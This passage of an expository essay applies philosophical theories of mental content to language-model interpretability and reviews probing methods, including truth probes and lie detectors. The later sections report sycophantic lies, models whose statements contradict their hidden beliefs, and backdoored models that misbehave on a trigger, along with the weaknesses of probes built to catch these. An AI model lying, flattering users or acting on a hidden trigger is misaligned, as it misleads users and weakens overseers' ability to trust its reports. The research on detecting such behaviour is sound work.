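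Fodor proposed instead that mistakes depend on correct cases. Foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. On his theory, a state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if every other cause depends on that law while the law doesn't depend on them. The dependence must also be current, not just historical. Otherwise, if a dog salivates at a bell because it once salivated at food, its saliva would mean "food".

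To apply this theory to the direction, we would have to find out whether the nearest noun would still affect it if the subject no longer could. Researchers could block the routes by which information about the subject reaches the verb's position, then measure the nearest noun's effect. If the nearest noun still had its effect, the direction would not mean the subject's number by Fodor's test. If each noun had its own route, neither noun's effect would depend on the other's, and the direction would have no content.

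Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a microelectrode or a drug could produce almost any brain event, whatever normally causes it. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they add numbers to activations to produce a "plural" state with no plural noun in the text. The intervention does not depend on plural subjects, so if we read Fodor's condition literally, a direction could lose its content because a researcher steered the model along it.

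### Functions and selection

Teleosemantic theories make content depend on what something is for. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. Its function determines which it measures. On the usual view, the function of an organism's part is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of that kind. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state can have the function of responding to dogs and fail to perform it by responding to a fox.

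The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories describes imaginary rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, and the trait spreads. But the neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading defenders of teleosemantics, have argued that the firing still means "dog", because only real dogs eat rabbits and so only sensitivity to dogs explains why the trait spread. A critic can reply that the firing should then mean "predator", since being predators is what mattered about dogs.

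Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things because these are usually flies, and Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's visual state represents when it does this. Millikan looks at how the frog uses the state. Snapping was useful because it caught food, so the state means something like "frog food". Neander looks at what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to, and concludes that the state means something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at an inedible pellet, its state is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's.

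The same disagreement arises for a model whose earlier layers pass on only the number of the nearest noun. Suppose its later layers predicted well during training because this noun usually had the same number as the subject. On Millikan's approach, the state they pass on would mean the subject's number, because the later layers needed that match to succeed. If the model produced "The keys to the cabinet is", the state would therefore misrepresent the subject as singular. On Neander's approach, the state would more plausibly mean the nearest noun's number, and it would be correct even though the verb was wrong. More probe data could not settle this, because both philosophers could accept every measurement.

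According to the entry on teleological accounts of mental content in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, the main objection to teleosemantics is that the mechanisms that make and use mental states lack determinate functions, so the theory cannot give those states determinate contents. Bergman suggests accepting indeterminacy as a real feature of some representations. The frog's state would have a content, but there would be no further fact about whether it was "fly" or "small dark thing". On that view, it may be a mistake to insist on exactly one label for the number direction. The data could still rule out some labels, for instance if the direction did not respond to the subject whenever another noun was closer.

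### Training as a source of functions

Natural selection did not act on the number direction, so teleosemantics applies to it only if training can give it a function. Neander's definition of function in physiology refers to ancestors and genes, which a language model does not have. Other accounts are broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Papineau appeals to learning, and that Justin Garson counts it as selection when some items persist and others don't, even if none of them reproduce.

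A language model learns mainly by gradient descent. In the first stage, pre-training, it predicts the next token of existing text, and the loss measures how badly it did:

L = −log P(actual next token | preceding text)

The procedure then changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If the text reads "The keys to the cabinet are" and the model gave "are" a low probability, the procedure adjusts the weights that contributed to that low probability.

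Gradient descent repeatedly alters a single network, whereas natural selection works by selecting among rivals. Fodor doubted that evolution could select for the firing of particular neurons, because brains are too plastic and vary too much between individuals. Gradient descent, however, computes a separate correction for every weight. It therefore offers a clearer causal explanation than evolution does of why a direction affects the verb, though a correlation that did nothing to reduce the loss could still have arisen as a by-product.

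Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, allows a system's functions to come from natural selection, from helping the system persist, or from learning with feedback. It also allows a state to represent by carrying information or by matching the structure of its target. In each case, the state's content is the relation to the world that explains how the system succeeds at the tasks that selection, persistence or learning has stabilised.

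This theory favours the view that the number direction represents the subject's number, not the nearest noun's. Writers make their verbs agree with their subjects, so a link with the subject's number explains why the model's predictions were correct. A link with the nearest noun's number helped only when the two nouns had the same number. It is harder to decide between the subject's number and the verb form, because the model was pre-trained to predict the writer's next word, and a link with that word explains its success at least as directly. If the direction also guided a later choice between "it" and "they", the subject's number would explain more of the model's success than the verb form would. To apply the theory, a researcher needs to know what the training rewarded and how the later layers use the direction.

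Whether a model's output counts as a failure can depend on which stage of training is taken to set its task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

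Williams argues that pre-training alone gives a model only the task of predicting likely text. A true answer often has a high probability, but training would not correct a false one that people commonly write. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores are used to train the model further. If the reviewers prefer honest and helpful answers, the meaning of the answers helps shape the model. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of answering truthfully.

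That conclusion faces a version of the problem with the rabbits. Reviewers can reward only what seems true, so a convincing falsehood may earn the same score as the truth. One can reply, as Millikan and Neander do about dogs, that the answers were worth rewarding because they were true. The reply is weaker here, because something that only looks like a dog doesn't eat rabbits, whereas an answer that only looks true still gets the reward.

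For grammatical number, pre-training probably matters most, because reviewers judge whole answers and few of their choices would depend on "is" or "are". Some philosophers of biology hold that a trait's function depends on what recent selection has favoured it for, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. By the same reasoning, if later training kept the number direction because it improved the answers, that stage could also be a source of the direction's function. If later training simply left the direction alone, its function would still come from pre-training.

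Theories that rely on history have a well-known problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact duplicate of a person. Landau and Keren use this "Swampman" to ask whether an artificial system needs the right history. Suppose a program that writes random numbers into a file happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. The two models would behave identically, but on a historical theory only the trained one would represent anything. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that it would acquire them by learning from its environment. The accidental model could not do that if its weights stayed frozen. Anyone who finds it absurd that the accidental model would represent nothing has a reason to look for content in how a system is organised now.

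### Matching structure

Structural theories base content on the map-like match of relations that Ramsey and Morgan discuss. Almost everyone who holds such a theory adds that the system must exploit the match. Williams divides this requirement in two, asking whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states and whether the system's success depends on how closely those relations match the ones outside the system.

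Grammatical number has little structure for such theories to use, since English nouns have only two numbers. A direction with a high and a low range matches the number of the subject, the number of the nearest noun and the form of the verb equally well. The pattern alone can't distinguish the three, so the theory has to rely on exploitation, which raises the questions about tasks and training again. A larger domain, such as a map of cities, allows a more informative match.

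Researchers have found several matches of that richer kind. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared a standard three-dimensional map of colours with the activations that colour words produce in BERT and similar models. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the locations of places and the dates of events from larger models. The events also appeared in chronological order along particular directions in the models' activations.

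These models learned from text alone, so it is hard to say what the match is with. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to two stranded islanders exchanging telegraph messages. It learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of the islanders, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller think its signals cannot mean coconuts to it. Williams raises a related doubt about the colour result. The use of colour words in text already mirrors the similarities among colours, so a model that relied only on the statistics of those words would match the colours by accident.

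This doubt does not apply to grammatical number, which is itself a feature of text, but it does apply to locations and to the truth of statements about the world. Williams proposes an experiment for such cases. People often mention Australia together with Sydney, although its capital is Canberra. A researcher could therefore adjust a model's activations to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs most common in text, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean more probable words for a model with only pre-training, and more true answers for a model trained to be truthful.

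Existing studies provide only partial evidence that models represent the real world. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that adding one particular vector inside a model could turn a country into its capital, such as "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". This suggests that the model uses a relation between activations, although the addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that models became worse at naming a city's country when activations were pushed away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. But the researchers scored the answers against real geography, used two models that had only been pre-trained, and did not test the rival possibility that the activations match word statistics. Williams therefore treats content about the real world as a serious possibility for these models, not an established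 fact.

### Roles and glosses

Conceptual role theories, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block have defended, explain a state's content by what leads to it and what it leads to. In the usual example, someone means "and" by a symbol if they are ready to infer both parts from the whole and the whole from both parts. The number direction would mean the subject's number if it had the effects that information about the subject should have. It should make "are" more likely, make "they" more likely in the next sentence, and support the answer "several" to a question about how many keys there were. If it affected only the next verb, the verb's form would be a better candidate for its content.

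A researcher can apply this theory without a record of the model's training, and an accidental copy of a trained model would share its contents. The main difficulty is deciding which of a state's effects determine its content. If all of them do, any change to the model slightly changes the content of every state, and no two models represent quite the same thing. If only some do, the theory needs a principled way to choose them. For example, when a state leads to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", a researcher could count that effect as part of the state's role or as a failure to play it.

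Frances Egan takes a deflationary view of content. She holds that a computational explanation explains by specifying the mathematical function a mechanism computes. On her view, describing the mechanism's states as being about edges or nouns is a gloss that connects this mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, summarises Egan as treating content attributions as theoretical posits, not as descriptions of intrinsic properties.

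On Egan's view, a researcher studying how the model usually gets agreement right may say that the direction represents the subject's number, while another studying its mistakes may say that it represents the number of the nearest noun. Both glosses can be good if the underlying mathematics is the same and each helps with its question. To apply the view, we need to know what the layer computes and what the explanation is for, but not how the model was trained. The view is less satisfying for labels such as "this is a test". A developer who asks whether a model represents that it is being tested wants a fact about the model, and may be dissatisfied with an answer that depends partly on the explainer's purposes. However, one can adopt Egan's view as a policy for writing reports without accepting it as the truth about minds.

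### How a system comes to represent at all

Most of these theories assume that a system represents and try to explain what its states mean. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representational states, and calls this the problem of representation genesis. Wu distinguishes natural information, statistical encoding and "content-manipulable" representation. Smoke carries natural information about fire. An activation in a trained network is a statistical encoding because it compresses regularities in the data. A content-manipulable representation is about something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards.

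Wu argues that the main philosophical frameworks presuppose this last kind of state when they try to explain its origin. On teleosemantics, Wu accepts that natural selection itself presupposes nothing about representation. But teleosemantics also requires something downstream to use the selected state as a guide, and Wu argues that a system with parts that do this already has the organisation we set out to explain.

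Whether this is circular depends on how we describe the downstream part. In a neural network, we can describe the later layers without mentioning content. They multiply, add and pass on numbers, and training changes how strongly they respond to a direction. Researchers can also save copies of a model throughout training and watch this response develop from random weights. A teleosemanticist could start from that description. Wu could reply that it yields only a statistical encoding, and that nobody has explained the step from there to sensitivity to content. This reply has some force because it applies Ramsey's demand for a representational job to the moment when the job begins. But it does not help settle the dispute about the direction's meaning, because Wu explicitly separates genesis from the question of what fixes content.

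### Does it help if many models agree?

One might think that an internal structure must represent something real if many models arrive at it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. For evidence, they measured how well models align, counting two models as aligned if inputs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's.

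Landau and Keren reply that alignment cannot determine content. Alignment shows that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, which would be just as true if their shared states meant "dog or fox". Two mercury columns might rise and fall together perfectly while one serves as a thermometer and the other as a pressure gauge. Likewise, two language models that both relied on the nearest noun for verb agreement would be closely aligned, and both might write "the keys to the cabinet is". Landau and Keren recommend finding out what the shared states represent by studying how later parts of each model use them in particular tasks.

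The evidence for convergence is itself in dispute. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that common measures of alignment give higher scores to larger models even when there is nothing to find. One cause is width. Suppose two unrelated sets of random activations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each standardised and uncorrelated, with n inputs. Their cross-covariance, a table of how each dimension of one varies with each dimension of the other, should be empty in principle. But the expected sum of its squared entries is:

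d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

This grows as the models get wider. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs could produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. One measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure is how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Chance overlap on this measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, and the measure's correlation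 with ability stayed near 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Landau and Keren cite this result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. The proofs concern chance similarity between the activations of two models, but Landau and Keren describe the result as a proof that larger models contain more chance correlations between activations and "target properties". The proofs don't involve any property that the activations might represent. The result supports their caution about alignment scores, but it doesn't directly help determine whether a state means "dog" or "dog or fox".

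The correction may also have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) traced the lost trend to correcting the best match over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 family, this changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the language models, the corrected scores kept the direction of their original trend. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question. Landau and Keren's argument does not depend on the answer, because even perfect alignment would leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

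### What researchers mean by the word

Scientists might share a working concept of representation even if philosophers disagree this much. Favela and Machery (2023) tested this in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* by asking researchers to apply the word to cases. The analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of 736 people who completed the survey. Each read about experiments in which part of a person's brain responded to pictures of things such as faces. They then rated six descriptions of the brain activity on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three implied that the activity was about something (it represented the pictures, was about them or identified them), two were causal (it responded to the pictures or processed them), and the sixth was that it carried information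 about them.

Every participant took part in all four studies. In three of them, Favela and Machery randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the story.

- In one study, the response came either from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. This made very little difference.
- In another, the area responded only to faces, or to houses as well. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented faces when it responded to nothing else. The effect for neuroscientists was too small to count as significant.
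- In a third, the story either reported a bare correlation or showed the area as part of a wider network for recognising faces. Favela and Machery found no evidence that this affected the use of "represents".
- In the last, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call this a misrepresentation. Philosophers were less reluctant.

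Nearly everyone surveyed agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular response represented a face, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the picture or processed it.

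The findings fit poorly with the theories of content, most of which give a central place to use and error. Favela and Machery infer that the concept of representation is imprecise and that science should perhaps reform or abandon it. As they mention, participants may instead have thought that the responses in these stories were not representations. Ramsey would say that we have no reason to call a neuron a representation if it merely fires at faces. This explanation of the survey results accounts less well for why a wider network made no difference. The survey also provides no direct evidence about machine learning, because Favela and Machery left computer scientists out when recruiting.

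Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, objects that sorting things into categories is only one use for a scientific concept. Engineers model traffic as a fluid because the equations are useful, and surveying them on whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point. The concept of representation might likewise help scientists build models even if they can't say which brain activity counts as representation. Richmond suggests testing what people can do with a concept. Psychologists have done this by comparing the predictions people make when they learn what something is for with those they make when they learn only how it works. Experimenters could run a similar test in interpretability by telling some researchers that a direction represents the subject's grammatical number and others only that it responds to plural subjects, then asking both groups to predict what the model will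 write after "The keys to the cabinet".

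## What probes show

Researchers usually start looking for a represented property by training a probe, whichever theory of content they prefer. They have trained probes for parts of speech, truth, deception and many other properties, nearly always with the same basic method.

### Training a probe

In the grammatical-number example, the researcher labels each recorded activation 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

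P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A total of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

A probe's trained weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers tend to name the direction after the probe's training labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines a layer's "truth direction" as the weights of a probe trained on true and false statements. On this definition, a layer can have a truth direction even if the model makes no use of whether a statement is true.

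The probe's score of 950 out of 1,000 means that a linear classifier trained in this way can recover the subject's number from this layer's activations on sentences like these. Changing the layer, the classifier, its training or the sentences could change the score. The score also needs a baseline, because if 90 per cent of the subjects were singular, a probe that always answered "singular" would score 900.

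*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about a 2019 paper, describes how probing results end up narrower than the hypothesis behind them. Researchers start with the hypothesis that a model has developed a notion of some linguistic property and uses it for the task it was trained on. They cannot test this directly, so they test whether a given family of classifiers, trained in a given way on given data, can predict the property on new examples better from the model's representations than from a baseline. This does not test whether the model uses the property.

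### Random labels as a control

The same post points out that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images just because we can train a network to label its photographs. The paper behind the post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns.

A probe trained to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, can succeed by memorising. If a word can be identified from its activation, a flexible probe can learn a lookup table from words to parts of speech, even if ELMo itself never groups words that way.

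To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it would then count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang had made them up, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them word by word. The tag has to stay the same for each word, since otherwise nothing the probe learned in training would help it on new sentences. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as:

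selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network did nearly as well on meaningless tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer helped and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

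In the grammatical-number example, the researcher could label each noun "singular" or "plural" by coin toss, so that "key" and "keys" might both be plural. Suppose the linear probe scores 95 per cent on actual grammatical number and 70 per cent on the coin-toss labels, for a selectivity of 25 points. A neural-network probe scores 96 per cent and 94 per cent, for a selectivity of 2 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the layer because it scores almost as well on the random labels. Its low selectivity doesn't show that number is missing from the layer either, since the linear probe detected it there.

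Selectivity can also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 to 96.6), but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have done better there because it could more easily identify the word. According to the blog post, this reopens the question of which layer better represents parts of speech but does not settle it.

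A control task detects only memorisation. A layer that registered only the nearest noun's number could still give a probe high selectivity, so the researcher also needs test sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number.

### Simple probes and powerful ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, and a theorem of information theory explains why this matters. Let s be a sentence, h(s) the layer's activation and Y the subject's number. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which is how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Because the model computes the activation from the sentence alone,

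I(h(s); Y) ≤ I(s; Y)

No layer can contain more information about whether the subject is singular or plural than the sentence itself does. If the sentence can be reconstructed from a layer, that layer contains exactly as much. In that case, as Hewitt and Liang note, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from the activations. Such a probe would in effect be a second language model that computes the grammar itself.

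Measuring the amount of information therefore can't distinguish a layer that has computed the subject's number from one that merely passes the words along. The model's processing can, however, change how easy the information is to extract. This is the main argument for simple probes, because if a single weighted sum recovers the subject's number, the probe had little opportunity to compute it.

Defenders of powerful probes reply that a model may encode a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Hewitt and Liang found some support for this when they trained probes on ELMo to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0 per cent, a network with one hidden layer 92.3, and one with two 93.9. But the network with one hidden layer scored higher, 93.0, on the control task. After Hewitt and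 Liang adjusted the probes for selectivity, the larger network still scored 92.8 per cent, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe, and they concluded that a bilinear function could not extract all of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

Another reason not to insist on linear probes is that a transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they might use a pattern that a linear probe misses. They might also make no use of a pattern that the probe finds. A linear probe is a reasonable measure of how accessible a property is, but it does not model the later layers that consume the activations.

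Barez and colleagues describe a compromise that Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, which scores a probe on both accuracy and complexity. A property then counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it, so encoding becomes a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and comparing the results with those from the activations of a randomly initialised network. This comparison is useful even for a linear probe, because Kutluozen and colleagues recovered hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a network that had learned nothing.

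### Do truth probes find truth?

A probe that could reliably read truth from a language model's activations might serve as a lie detector, so researchers have probed for truth more than for most properties. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes to separate true from false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, with fairly good results.

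Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific facts that were not in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus negated statements about companies. This raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

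The original probes had evidently detected a property that correlates with truth in short affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that would have passed the original test, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Better data can exclude some of them. But to train a truth probe, researchers need statements they can label confidently, and most of those are already widely accepted and easy to check.

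Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. They trained a probe on pairs of statements, each consisting of a claim and its negation, and asked only that its two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, be consistent and decisive:

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A probe can bring this loss to zero by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one, regardless of which are true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on the last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. This happened even though they had rescaled the activations as Burns and colleagues recommended, a step meant to remove the grammatical difference.

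### Later work on truth

Later researchers traced part of the trouble with negation to two directions in activation space. One direction separates true sentences from false ones in the same way for all sentences, while the other separates them in reverse when a sentence contains "not". Lennart Bürger and colleagues described both directions at a single layer in 2024, and Poulis and colleagues then followed them through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

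Poulis and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4. Probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated sentences, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe worked on both. The two directions were about equally important at layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had examined, but the general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

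This doesn't fully account for Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They took their activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where one would expect the general direction to dominate. Their model was older and their probes were nonlinear, and either might explain the difference.

Even in the better layers, the probes Poulis and colleagues trained had limits. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct gave a direction almost perpendicular to the one found by just presenting the statement. A probe trained on counting claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82.

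*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures do not show that a model has several separate notions of truth, because a general direction might exist even if a probe trained on one kind of statement doesn't find it. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), some researchers had inferred separate notions in 2025, after finding that probes transferred between similar tasks but not between different ones.

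One study trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A single probe trained on every kind of example, including these lies, did well on all of them.

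So at least one direction separates truth from falsehood across all these cases. But it may be a weighted sum of several narrow signals, each of which tracks truth for one kind of statement. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas pushing along narrower ones increased its confidence in correct answers. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to answer truthfully.

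### From truth to lies

To detect a lie, a probe must register that a statement conflicts with what the model believes, but researchers rarely know what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning revealed hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Two kinds of activation probe did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. The only detector that still performed well read the models' written reasoning, which gave it an unfair advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

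von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a more specific diagnosis. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone who gets the facts wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight probes from earlier work, including one of Cooney's. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer followed an ordinary prompt and every false one followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.

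When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role-play prompt, some of the probes performed much worse. The score of Cooney's probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning the probe usually ranked the false answer as more honest.

One reason appears to be that the probes were tracking obedience. In a further test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes were used to compare "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such pairs. In ordinary training data, a model that lies is usually also breaking a rule it was trained to follow, so a probe can't distinguish lying from disobedience.

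Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer disobeyed the instruction. The probe scored 0.98 on the role-play answers, even when both answers followed the same prompt, and 1.00 on the obedience test. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to keep the probe from confusing truth with obedience, but the role-play result is an improvement. They expect other confusions remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, Cooney's probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

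The new probe still leaves one alternative open, which is that it tracks the assistant's usual answer rather than the truth. To decide what a model "believes", von Klinski and colleagues asked it each question as a normal assistant and discarded any question it got wrong, so the truth and the assistant's usual answer are always the same on the remaining questions. Telling the two apart would require testing the probe on questions the assistant usually gets wrong. Even if the probe tracks the usual answer and not the truth, it would still be useful for catching lies.

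### How strong is the evidence for a medical claim?

Truth probes gave misleading results when their labels coincided with another feature of the data. In a study of medical claims, that feature was vocabulary. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked whether language models register how well supported a claim is, as distinct from whether it is true. The study used 20,611 claims with one of four evidence grades, from high to very low, and 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

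A linear probe recovered the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When asked to state the grade, the models that gave usable answers were right about 22 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options, while the probe was right about 47 per cent of the time. This gap could be read as evidence that the models represent the grade but fail to report it.

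But Tayebi Arasteh also trained a classifier without model activations, using only how often words and short strings of letters occur in each claim. It scored 78.9, while the best probe score among the 22 models was 75.7. Adding the activations to these frequencies lowered the score by 5.6 points on average. The smallest model gave the highest probe score, which would be odd if the probe were measuring an understanding of medicine.

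A claim's wording could reveal its grade because each source has its own style. Almost all the very-low claims came from a single database of trial reports, while most high-grade claims were official recommendations or concerned once-standard treatments that trials had since overturned. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on claims from two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third, the median score was 52.0, which is about chance.

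Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal is "largely lexical", but still concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that they do not express. A model's activations are computed from the words of the claim, so we should expect them to carry some of the information in those words. These scores give no reason to think that the model has also assessed the evidence.

These results don't quite rule out that the activations carry information beyond vocabulary. Adding activations to word counts cannot remove information, so the drop of 5.6 points must come from the way the classifier learned. With thousands of extra numbers per claim and about 14,000 claims to train on, a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Larger models have longer activations, so this problem might also help explain their lower scores. A better probe might find information beyond vocabulary,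 but to show this it would have to score higher than a classifier trained on word counts alone.

### What a score supports

A good probe score supports the information claim, one of the four claims in "This layer represents grammatical number", provided that the probe beats a suitable baseline. The researcher should also report the layer, the kind of classifier and the sentences used. Careful test data can help with the content claim by ruling out rival properties, such as the nearest noun's number. But this shows only which property the activations track most closely, and on several theories of content a state can represent a property other than the one it tracks most closely.

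A probe cannot support the claim that a model uses the information in its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by betting against him. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate predictions that play no part in what the model does. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

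Without evidence that the model uses a state, the claim that the state plays a representational role is unsupported. Even a perfect probe score shows at most that the state is what Ramsey calls a receptor. Strictly, the score meets only the first of Dretske's two conditions, because it doesn't show that the model came to use the state because of what it indicates.

The information claim is enough for some purposes. A probe used as an alarm, for example, only has to go off at the right time, whether or not the model uses the signal it detects. Barez and colleagues describe work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe built from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous distinguished triggered prompts from others with an AUROC above 0.99. But a probe that works on one model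 and one kind of misbehaviour may not work on another. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a second probe in the same way from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and it scored only 0.55 when von Klinski and colleagues tried it on role-play answers.

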